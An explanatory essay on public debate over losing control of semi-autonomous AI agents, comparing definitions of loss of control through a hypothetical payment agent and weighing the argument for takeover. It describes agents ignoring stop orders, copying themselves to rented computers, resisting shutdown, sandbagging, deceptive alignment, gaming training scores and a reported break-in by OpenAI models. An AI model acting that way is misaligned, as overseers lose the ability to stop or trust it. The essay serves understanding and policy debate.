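# AI Loss of Control in Public Debate: Should Society Deliberately Weigh the Risks of Semi-Autonomous Software?

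## What is semi-autonomous AI software, and when did its control become a public question?

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Semi-autonomous AI software means agents that choose most of those steps themselves, while a person sets the task and can, in principle, intervene. An agent can send an email, change a file or spend money itself, whereas a chatbot only produces an answer for somebody to act on.

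Public debate about this software is mainly about control, meaning whether people can reliably direct, correct and stop it, and who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Mathematicians raised the worry in the 1950s, long before the software existed. A panel of leading AI researchers examined it in 2009 and was mostly unconvinced. In 2026 it became a regular subject of news coverage.

### How an agent works

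Most agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't carry out actions itself, so a second, fairly conventional program reads its output and carries out the actions specified there.

Suppose Maria types, "Book me a trip to Lisbon for the conference on 12 May, under €900, on the company card." The surrounding program passes this goal to the model, along with a list of available tools (a browser, her calendar, her email, a payment form). The model produces a request for one action, such as opening her calendar for that week. The program opens the calendar and adds the result to the text, showing that Maria has a meeting until three on the 11th. The model processes the whole text and produces the next request, a search for flights after five. This repeats until the model produces a message that the task is finished, or until the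 loop reaches a limit on time or money that somebody set.

Nobody writes this sequence of steps in advance. An old-fashioned booking script follows steps a programmer wrote, so it breaks when the airline redesigns its website, whereas an agent tries another way to make the booking. This flexibility is most of what makes an agent useful, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything the agent will do. Every action still has to pass through the surrounding program, so the people who run the agent can have that program check actions before allowing them.

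Whether the agent does what Maria wants is a question of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A flight to Lisbon for under €900 with two changes and a night on an airport bench would meet her request as worded, but it would annoy her very much.

### One booking, supervised in different ways

Human oversight covers how people watch, approve, correct or halt what an AI system does. How they do this for a booking can vary a lot.

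Maria might approve every step. She clicks yes when the agent proposes to open the airline's site and no when it proposes a flight to the wrong airport, so she can stop a mistake with one click. But a booking might take forty steps, nearly all of them harmless, and someone who has clicked yes thirty-nine times is probably not reading the fortieth. Maria also saves very little time this way.

Or she might approve only some steps, letting the agent search and compare freely but having it stop before any payment over €50. This uses her attention much better, provided the rule covers the actions that matter. A rule about payments would not stop the agent from cancelling her existing hotel reservation to free up the budget, or from emailing a scan of her passport to a guest house that asked for it.

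Or she might wait until Friday to read a log of everything the agent did, and find that it bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. The log helps her company see where the booking went wrong and write a better rule, but it doesn't get the money back.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay largely sceptical of alarm about AI, sorts weapons in a similar way. A "human-in-the-loop" weapon needs a person's command before it picks a target or uses force; the essay's example is Israel's Iron Dome. A "human-on-the-loop" weapon can select targets and fire without help, but a person can override it, as with a sentry robot South Korea placed along the demilitarized zone. A fully autonomous weapon runs with no human input. When Maria approves each click, she is in the loop. If she only reads the log on Friday, she is too late to override anything, and the agent was in effect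 fully autonomous for that trip after she set the goal.

Much semi-autonomous software runs with a person "on the loop", meaning that the person could stop it if they were watching. The computer scientists Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, pointed to airline accidents that investigators had linked to misunderstandings as pilots took over from autopilots. Someone who hasn't been following closely doesn't understand the situation well enough to respond well. So knowing that a stop button exists is little help in judging how much control anyone has.

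### What gives an agent its reach

The damage a poorly supervised agent can do depends on three factors that can easily vary independently: how long it works alone, which tools and permissions it has, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

Time matters because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets 99 steps in 100 right, and its errors are independent and go unnoticed. It completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Real agents catch and repair some of their own errors, so these percentages are too low, but the chance of success still seems to fall as the number of steps grows.

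What an agent is permitted to do can easily matter more than how long it runs. An agent that can only read flight timetables may run all night and do nothing worse than waste electricity, but one with the company card can do real harm in ten seconds. Dietterich and Horvitz made this point about far larger stakes. They wrote that an autonomous system with access to major financial markets, large weapons systems or devices that synthesize biologically active molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks."

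Some of the software's mistakes are easier to undo than others. If it books the wrong fare, cancelling is a nuisance when the fare is refundable, but the money is lost when it isn't. An email sent to the wrong client can't be taken back.

Developers try to limit both permissions and permanence with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program under test away from real systems. In a sandbox, Maria's agent would use a fake card to book on a copy of the airline's site, and the developers could delete everything afterwards. But a sandbox is itself software and can have flaws that let the program reach real systems.

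### How long can agents work alone?

Time gets most of the public attention among the factors that determine an agent's reach, perhaps because of a famous chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people needed. The headline measure is the 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person about five hours.

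A model's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, is different from how long the model itself runs. By late 2025 Anthropic, Claude's developer, had claimed that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours of clock time and build a whole workplace chat app, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work). In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours of human work, for Claude Opus 4.5.

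Opus 4.5 was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported that figure in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but told readers not to take it literally, because the test contains few very long tasks and the human times for those are often guesses. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

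The trend is more reliable than any single data point. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The trend still needs some caution, because the standard calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. On that assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Fithian dropped the assumption, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This makes the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early climb may have required less improvement in ability than the standard calculation implies.

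The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) noted in April that METR's chart covered only programming and AI research, and did not measure the jobs AI could displace or the likelihood of an AI takeover. METR widened the test in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

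Figures from actual workplaces are lower. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, that real work is messy, and that the gap between the two is widening.

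Naam seems right that nobody should read 12 hours on METR's test as 12 hours of dependable office work. OpenAI's numbers, though, come from the company itself, and they more than doubled in seven months for the longer tasks. METR's test may be the better guide to risks such as breaking into computer systems, where success is fairly clear. The public figures also lag behind the technology. METR warns in its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements can arrive some time after a model's release or never, and Rodriguez describes three models inside Anthropic that outperform anything the public has seen.

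### How control became a public question

The fear of losing control of machines began in fiction. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, traces it to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and lists the mathematician Alan Turing among the first scientists to issue a warning. Turing gave his warning to a general audience in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk.

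In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that making a machine does not guarantee that people can always interfere with it, contrary to the belief of "the man in the street." He cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

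Wiener's deeper concern was speed. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism is too late to be useful. A person who can stop a machine also needs information that shows when to stop it. Wiener compared lacking this information to ataxia, a condition in which patients may have sound muscles but fall over because no signal reports where their limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

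The field took up the question formally half a century later. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to consider policies that might constrain the behaviour of "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", according to the terms of reference in its *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

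Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" among the panellists about large-scale loss of control and proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 amid a moratorium on some genetic research. Horvitz and Selman played down the parallel because the biologists faced a sudden new power, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* later claimed that some participants had called for a pause, but the panel's interim report records no such call. It does record a shared wish for more research on verifying what complex systems will do and on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control.

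That calm depended heavily on slow progress, and it didn't last. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist to researchers. About five years later, he found that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

Dietterich and Horvitz, writing during this shift, wanted computer scientists to investigate loss of control "via any pathway", even though they judged the risk very small and far off. They put more weight on nearer dangers: software bugs, cyberattacks, botched handovers between people and machines, the effect on jobs and wages, and instructions that a machine follows too literally. They illustrated the last danger with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had, and updated it with a self-driving car that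 drives at 125 miles an hour because someone told it to reach the airport as quickly as possible. None of these nearer dangers requires superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

Other writers still considered the larger fear academic. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, which appeared after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, argued that smart machines "have no goals or motivations of their own" and that slowing AI research would cost lives in medicine and rescue work. Yet it also called for a layer of AI to supervise every smart machine, partly because no human supervisor could react in a split second, a limitation that had worried Wiener.

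In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warnings were now clearly coming from within the field too, but they were still forecasts. In 2026, AI agents acted on real computer systems without permission, which gave the press actual incidents to report.

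## What does "loss of control" mean?

Whether the incidents of 2026 count as loss of control depends on whose definition one uses. The phrase already had several meanings before AI researchers adopted it. In car safety it can mean a car leaving its driver's intended path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched such industries for a definition that would also work for AI and found none. Writers on AI also disagreed about what the phrase meant.

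An example makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose the company where Maria works has a second agent, which pays suppliers' invoices. At ten on Tuesday morning Daniel, in accounts, sees it paying some invoices twice and tells it to stop. It keeps paying. Daniel tells it again, calls the IT department, and waits while they work out which password the agent uses to reach the bank. At four in the afternoon they cancel the password and the payments stop. By then the agent has sent out €200,000, all of which the bank recovers within a week.

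Most people would probably say that the company lost control of its agent for six hours. The published definitions lead to several different answers.

### What the official wordings count

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science by a large international group of experts. Its 2025 edition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, used "loss of control" only for scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system has "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control."

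This is a demanding definition. If the company can't stop the agent but the bank can, the agent is still within someone's control. An agent that a thief has stolen and put to work is also within someone's control, so that would be misuse. Tuesday's incident doesn't count either, because Daniel's colleagues always had a clear path back, even though they took six hours to find the right password. The definition doesn't settle whether a path that is possible but extremely slow and expensive is "clear".

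The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, sets a much lower bar. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't require the loss to be permanent or even harmful. Daniel could neither direct the agent nor shut it down, so on a literal reading Tuesday's incident counts as loss of control. A lawyer might object that the Code refers to a model, whereas the fault could have been in the program around it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also quotes the Code's list of possible sources of the risk, which includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. A faulty stop button isn't on the list, but the list only gives causes from which the risk "may" emerge, so it doesn't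 rule out others.

Stix and colleagues think the literal reading is wrong because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk. Systemic risks must have a "significant impact on the Union market", and a batch of duplicate invoices doesn't have one. This is a good argument about what the Code requires of developers, but it won't help much in public debate, where people are likely to see the one-sentence definition without the appendix that qualifies it.

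The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel the General Assembly set up in 2025, refers to "retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems", which implies that people have control now and need to keep it. The phrase sets no minimum for harm or duration. But the panel also lists loss of control among the risks that arise where "AI behaviour diverges from human goals and values", so the cause matters. If the agent received Daniel's instruction and carried on, the case fits. If a bug kept the instruction from reaching the model, the agent was still following its last order, and what happened on Tuesday looks more like an ordinary breakdown. Daniel couldn't have known which it was as he watched the money leave.

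A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal may have the broadest definition. Its list, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The last item is unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity", and it is unclear whether the harm condition applies to the whole list or only to that item. If it applies only to that item, Maria's travel agent met the definition of loss of control when it bought a ticket for the wrong week.

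Writers also disagree about how capable the AI has to be. Some reserve the term for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

### Sorting cases by how bad they are

Stix and colleagues propose to deal with this by separating degrees of trouble. They order cases by severity, meaning how many people a case affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three categories:

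- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, though people can eventually do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest possible severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

Only bounded and strict loss of control count as loss of control. Deviation is undesirable, but it has a separate name so that people don't confuse it with loss of control, which is much worse.

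To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions. Twelve had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. Eight of these were bounded, including two engineered pandemics and a large war, and the other four ended in extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss comes from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion after inflation). Daniel's €200,000 is several thousand times smaller, so what happened on Tuesday was a deviation.

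The $1.4 billion threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the taxonomy's boundaries are meant only as rough guides. The least costly of the twelve scenarios cost about $30 billion, so a threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion would fit them just as well. Stix and colleagues also infer from the lack of small scenarios in the literature that "loss of control" doesn't cover small events. But that lack may only reflect what seemed worth writing about, since researchers who write scenarios are mostly worried about disasters, not minor failures such as an agent paying some invoices twice.

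A more serious problem is that the chart doesn't measure severity and persistence separately. Persistence is hard to price on its own, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both, which gives every scenario equal severity and persistence. The chart therefore can't show an AI system that nobody can stop but that hasn't yet done much damage. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI, because it was too uncertain.

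### Control over what?

All these definitions concern control of an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people care more about whether they can still get what they want. A farmer with complete control of his fields and a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, provided the outcome isn't already certain. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Someone who buys a ticket in a fair lottery doesn't control the result either, even if she wins. In their account, being in control has four requirements.

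People must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament can't set goals. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport has failed to change his goal, and he may miss his flight and lose the whole holiday. The company met this requirement on Tuesday because Daniel quickly changed the goal from paying invoices to stopping payments.

They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, which repeats so they can see what their last action did. Any part of the loop can fail. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the crew eventually lost control of the aircraft. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers correctly identified the danger that cold weather posed to the space shuttle's seals, but NASA's managers decided to launch anyway. Daniel saw the duplicate payments and made the right decision,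 but his action had no effect.

The loop must have enough capacity to cope with disturbances, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". A heating system that manages most winters may be too weak for a blizzard. Capacity includes speed and timing. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only in business hours, so when an incident happened outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy. The company's IT department did stop the agent, but it took six hours, a long time for software that can make a payment every few seconds.

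Finally, the smaller goals must serve the larger ones. A delivery firm loses control of its parcels if a driver decides to steal them, even if the driver's own plan is going well. If the payment agent's goal was to empty the invoice queue, it might have pursued it efficiently while undermining the company's goal of paying each supplier once.

Capacity and alignment often conflict. With more freedom, the payment agent could sort out an unusual invoice without help, but it could also go wrong in more ways.

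The four requirements overlap, so one event can often count as a failure of several of them. Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who has lost control, and at what level. When the Titanic sank, the captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America. On Tuesday the company could not stop its payments, but it still had control over whether it stayed in business.

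Their most important conclusion is that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Daniel's agent, for example, gained no control on Tuesday. Similarly, too much AI-generated fake evidence may leave a court's judges unable to decide cases properly, even though no AI system has taken over the court or tried to. This can happen with AI far below superintelligence.

This approach covers too much. It counts both a missed flight and a drunk driver's bad decision as some loss of control, and a regulator can't do much with a category that broad. The four requirements are more useful for finding out what went wrong than for deciding whether the public should be alarmed.

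### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to Daniel's Tuesday show what each definition depends on. The table gives the verdicts, with the EU Code read literally.

| Definition | Tuesday as it happened | Nobody notices | The payments can't be reversed | The agent has copied itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2025 wording) | No | No | No | Yes, if there is no clear way to stop the copy |
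| EU Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Nations panel's wording | Yes, if the agent disregarded the instruction | Same | Same | Yes, if nobody wanted the copy |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation, unless the damage becomes enormous |
| Chin and colleagues | Lost over payments, kept over staying in business | Same, with a different cause | May now include staying in business | Also lost over getting rid of the agent |

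Suppose Daniel tells the agent to stop and goes into a meeting, assuming that it has. Nobody looks again until four, when IT cancels the password. No definition's verdict changes, even though it seems much worse that nobody was watching. Most of these definitions concern what people are able to do, and cancelling the password would have worked just as well at five past ten. The diagnosis does change, because the company's loop now fails at sensing as well as at acting. Barrett and colleagues draw a relevant distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Definitions based on ability handle passive loss badly, because a company that never checks its agent may still be able to stop it.

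Now suppose Daniel is watching, but the bank can't recover the company's €200,000. Most of the verdicts stay the same. The International AI Safety Report's wording is about regaining control of the system, not the money. Stix and colleagues explain persistence with a row of falling dominoes, where it measures how hard it is to stop the row partway, not how hard it is to stand the fallen dominoes up again. They are less consistent about strict loss of control, where they do consider whether society could ever recover. Only Chin and colleagues' verdict may change, because if the €200,000 was for this month's wages, a failure over payments has become a failure to keep the company going.

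The copy makes the biggest difference. Suppose that when IT cancels the password, a second copy of the agent is running on a rented computer elsewhere, with its own access to the company's accounts. If IT knows which firm rents out the computer, one phone call may be enough to shut the copy down, and under the International AI Safety Report's definition this is still not loss of control. If nobody can find the copy, it is loss of control, even if the copy has only spent another €50. Stix and colleagues' taxonomy would class the same case as a deviation, because the damage is tiny. The International AI Safety Report's wording seems better here, because an agent that nobody can find or stop is alarming even before it has done much damage, which is also when it is easiest to deal with.

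Loss of control can occur without harm. If every payment the agent made in those six hours had been correct, the company would have lost nothing, but it would still have had a payment system it couldn't stop. According to Barrett and colleagues, most writers treat loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, although some count it as a harm in its own right. Either view gives the company a reason to fix the stop button before Wednesday.

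### How the argument goes wrong

Suppose a newspaper reports the events of Daniel's Tuesday under the headline "AI out of control". One reader, who uses "loss of control" roughly as the EU Code does, says it has already begun. Another takes the phrase to mean that machines have permanently taken over, and calls the claim ridiculous because the AI stopped when somebody cancelled a password. Each is right by their own definition, and they could quickly resolve the disagreement if either asked what the other meant.

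The problem gets worse when the two readers draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. The first collects thirty similar incidents and presents them as proof that a takeover is close. Those incidents show that agents sometimes ignore instructions or that stop buttons sometimes fail, but predicting a system that nobody can stop requires a further argument. The second reader points out how easily all thirty incidents ended and concludes that a takeover can't happen. The easy endings show that those thirty agents were easy to stop, but they are much weaker evidence about a more capable agent with wider access.

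Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will encourage "crying wolf", but they also say that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for larger losses. Whether small failures predict large ones depends on how AI systems behave, so nobody can settle it by choosing a definition.

The choice of definition still matters for law. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of frontier models should identify and report. If a reporting rule defines the term very widely, officials will spend their time on minor errors such as duplicate invoices, but if it covers only systems that people have no clear way to bring back under control, the first report may arrive too late for officials to do much.

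For most public discussion, "loss of control" should probably have its plain meaning, that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is close to the EU Code's definition, and it covers what happened on Tuesday. But anyone who uses the term this way should say who has lost control, for how long, and how much harm has followed, and anyone who means a permanent takeover should say so.

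### Did people ever have control?

Some critics reject the whole discussion, arguing that people can't lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues attribute this objection to Lee and also discuss a related view from Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. According to Watson and Brezovec, a political system or a public debate runs on its own logic. Outsiders can disturb it but can't command it, so they think control is a fantasy. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means learning how a system works and intervening in ways that suit it.

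This is partly true. No government controls its economy the way a driver controls a car. Maria's company never had complete control of its payments either, since human clerks sometimes pay invoices twice. Chin and colleagues agree that absolute control is impossible, partly because no system can handle every possible disturbance, and partly because anyone who delegates work gives up some control over it.

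They reply that partial control is still worth having and can still be lost. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a field without directing each sheep. They also point out that attunement, which means observing a system and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control, so much of the dispute is about which word to use. Without some such word, it is hard to distinguish a system that people can steer from one that they can't. If the stop instruction worked on Monday and failed on Tuesday, the company has lost control that it had on Monday, even though that control was imperfect.

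The objection is stronger against claims about humanity as a whole, because nobody can decide for humanity the way a company's managers can decide to stop its payments. Chin and colleagues argue that a scattered group can set and reach goals without a central authority, as mathematicians on several continents do. That seems right about mathematicians, but they have a much stronger shared purpose than eight billion people do. So anyone who claims that humanity could lose control of its future should be able to name some decisions that people can now make together but would no longer be able to.

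## How could people lose control of software they built?

Daniel's colleagues regained control of the payment agent by cancelling one password, and the agent did nothing to prevent it. People who fear a permanent loss of control have a different case in mind, in which a much more capable agent works against the attempt to stop it and succeeds. Their argument for a sudden loss has five premises:

1. AI agents will become able to outmanoeuvre the people who oversee them.
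2. Some agents will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. For many goals, it is useful to keep access to computers and money and to avoid shutdown.
4. Oversight will miss what such an agent is doing, or fail to stop it.
5. People will not be able to reverse the result.

The conclusion depends on all five. People could also lose control without any agent working against anyone, either slowly, as institutions hand decisions to AI, or by accident, when many agents interact badly.

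### Could agents outmanoeuvre their overseers?

To escape people's control, an agent only has to be better than they are at the few tasks that containing it depends on, such as finding flaws in software. METR has measured fast progress on similar tasks. The agent may also be much faster than people. Barrett and colleagues point out that people who can't react in time have to predict what a system will do, and may do so badly if the system is complex. If Daniel takes two minutes to read an alert, an agent that makes a payment every three seconds will have made forty more by the time he finishes.

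The best-known critics of this premise, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that ability turns into power so quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long chain between a new ability and its effects. A company has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and institutions often have to change their rules. An AI model may draft excellent contracts, but it can't sign one until somebody gives it the authority. People also get better at their own work by using AI, and overseers can use these tools too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction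 about persuasion matters more for control, because an agent that could talk Daniel's IT department into leaving its password alone would be very hard to stop.

But the chain mostly slows authorised uses of AI. In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that attackers can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They meant human attackers, but the point seems to apply to an agent that exceeds its permissions, because it starts with whatever access someone has given it. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies just because its first effects are gradual.

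Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models learn mainly from text, lack a good model of the physical world and can't plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. If he is right, some of the grander scenarios are a long way off. But an agent doesn't need a good model of the physical world to break into a server. AI seems fairly likely to outmanoeuvre people in work done entirely on computers, but that is much less certain in anything that depends on factories, armies or politics.

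### Where would unintended goals come from?

Here, an agent has a goal if its actions keep pushing towards some outcome even when circumstances change. Developers have a language model attempt tasks many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write goals into it directly. Barrett and colleagues describe two ways this training can go wrong.

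Suppose the developers of Daniel's payment agent want it to pay each invoice once, but they score it on how fast it empties the queue. No supplier in their tests sends the same invoice twice, so an agent with either goal would pass. But Daniel's suppliers attach a second copy of the invoice to every reminder, and the agent pays both. Researchers call this outer misalignment, because the score did not measure what the developers wanted.

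Now suppose the score is right, but every test invoice comes from a real supplier. The model could learn to pay anything laid out like an invoice and still pass every test, then pay a fraudster who sends a fake one. This is inner misalignment, where the model has learned something other than what the developers rewarded. The most worrying version is deceptive alignment, in which a model that can tell a test from real use behaves well only during the test.

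In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the company said its AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", but some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. OpenAI had itself chosen the training and reduced the safeguards for the test. Critics who object to describing models as having goals would go further, arguing that training rewarded high scores and the models found a way to get them, which explains their actions without referring to desires.

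The risk doesn't depend on whether software has desires, and it may well have none. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, makes this point about a system that pursues an objective persistently: "It need not become conscious or desire to harm us." Capability, access and a poorly constrained objective may be enough to cause harm. A break-in does the same damage whether the agent wanted a high score or had only learned to produce one.

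If the critics are right and an agent has only learned to raise test scores, it probably isn't making long-term plans, and its developers can correct it by changing what they reward if they notice the problem.

### Why would software avoid shutdown?

A payment agent can't pay invoices if its password has been cancelled, and no agent can finish a booking or a piece of code after somebody has switched it off. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that very different final goals can therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. This is known as instrumental convergence. Software only has to plan well enough to account for what its plan depends on; it doesn't have to fear death.

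But an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Maria's booking agent finishes within an hour, so running until next week wouldn't help with the booking. Resisting shutdown is also risky for an agent, because people who notice will probably take away its access. And developers can train agents to stop when told to by rewarding them for it.

These points are good for short tasks, but they get weaker as companies give agents open-ended work, such as keeping suppliers paid indefinitely. Rewarding obedience also runs into the difficulty that Daniel's developers had with duplicate invoices. An agent that always stops during tests may have learned to stop in general or only when it is in a test. It is almost self-evident that access is useful for many goals, but experiments are needed to find out how often agents will act on that.

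Barrett and colleagues also describe a refusal that doesn't stem from bad goals. Suppose Daniel orders a stop halfway through a transfer between two accounts, and stopping there would leave the company unable to pay wages. An agent that finished the transfer first might be doing what its designers intended. To Daniel, however, it would look the same as an agent that ignored him for a worse reason. A company that gets used to sensible refusals may be slow to recognise a dangerous one.

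### Would oversight catch it?

Narayanan and Kapoor are most optimistic about oversight. In the 2025 guide they argue that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The bank could refuse any payment over €5,000 that a second person hasn't approved, and any second payment against the same invoice number. Those rules would work just as well on a badly aligned agent, even if nobody knew its goals. Barrett and colleagues note a partial precedent in management, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than she does. They caution that AI may differ in its speed and in the scale on which it can deceive.

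Control has been less reliable in practice than in theory. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known methods would have prevented July's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, but that keeping control in future will need investment. If they are right, one of the world's richest AI developers hadn't applied those methods properly. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran two tabletop exercises, in which people talked through a loss-of-control emergency at an AI laboratory. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* concludes that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Such exercises can't show what an agent would do, but they do test human procedures, and slow procedures are a large part of the worry.

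An otherwise sound check can fail if it isn't repeated. The engineer Daniel Alabi told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI had relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. New risks can arise during a long task, so Alabi wants a new assessment whenever the agent gains a tool or an ability.

Overseers can also misjudge the system. A model may have abilities that nobody noticed, or may have performed below its real level in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The safeguards then suit a weaker system than the one in use. An agent also has to check that a stop instruction really comes from Daniel, and Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with its own aims could manipulate this check and treat him as an impostor.

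### Could people undo it?

Software depends on people to supply its machines with electricity, repairs and new chips. If an agent took over a company's network, somebody could still cut the power to the building that houses the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that society can build what they call resilience by spreading its defences widely, so that no single failure decides the outcome.

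Cutting the power is easy only if people know where the software is running and can do without the machines it runs on. Copies of an agent on rented computers in several countries would be hard to find. If hospitals and payrolls ran on the same machines, people might hesitate to shut them down even after finding them. *TASRA* compares this with the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. It also describes ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and then spend their lives protecting the trees.

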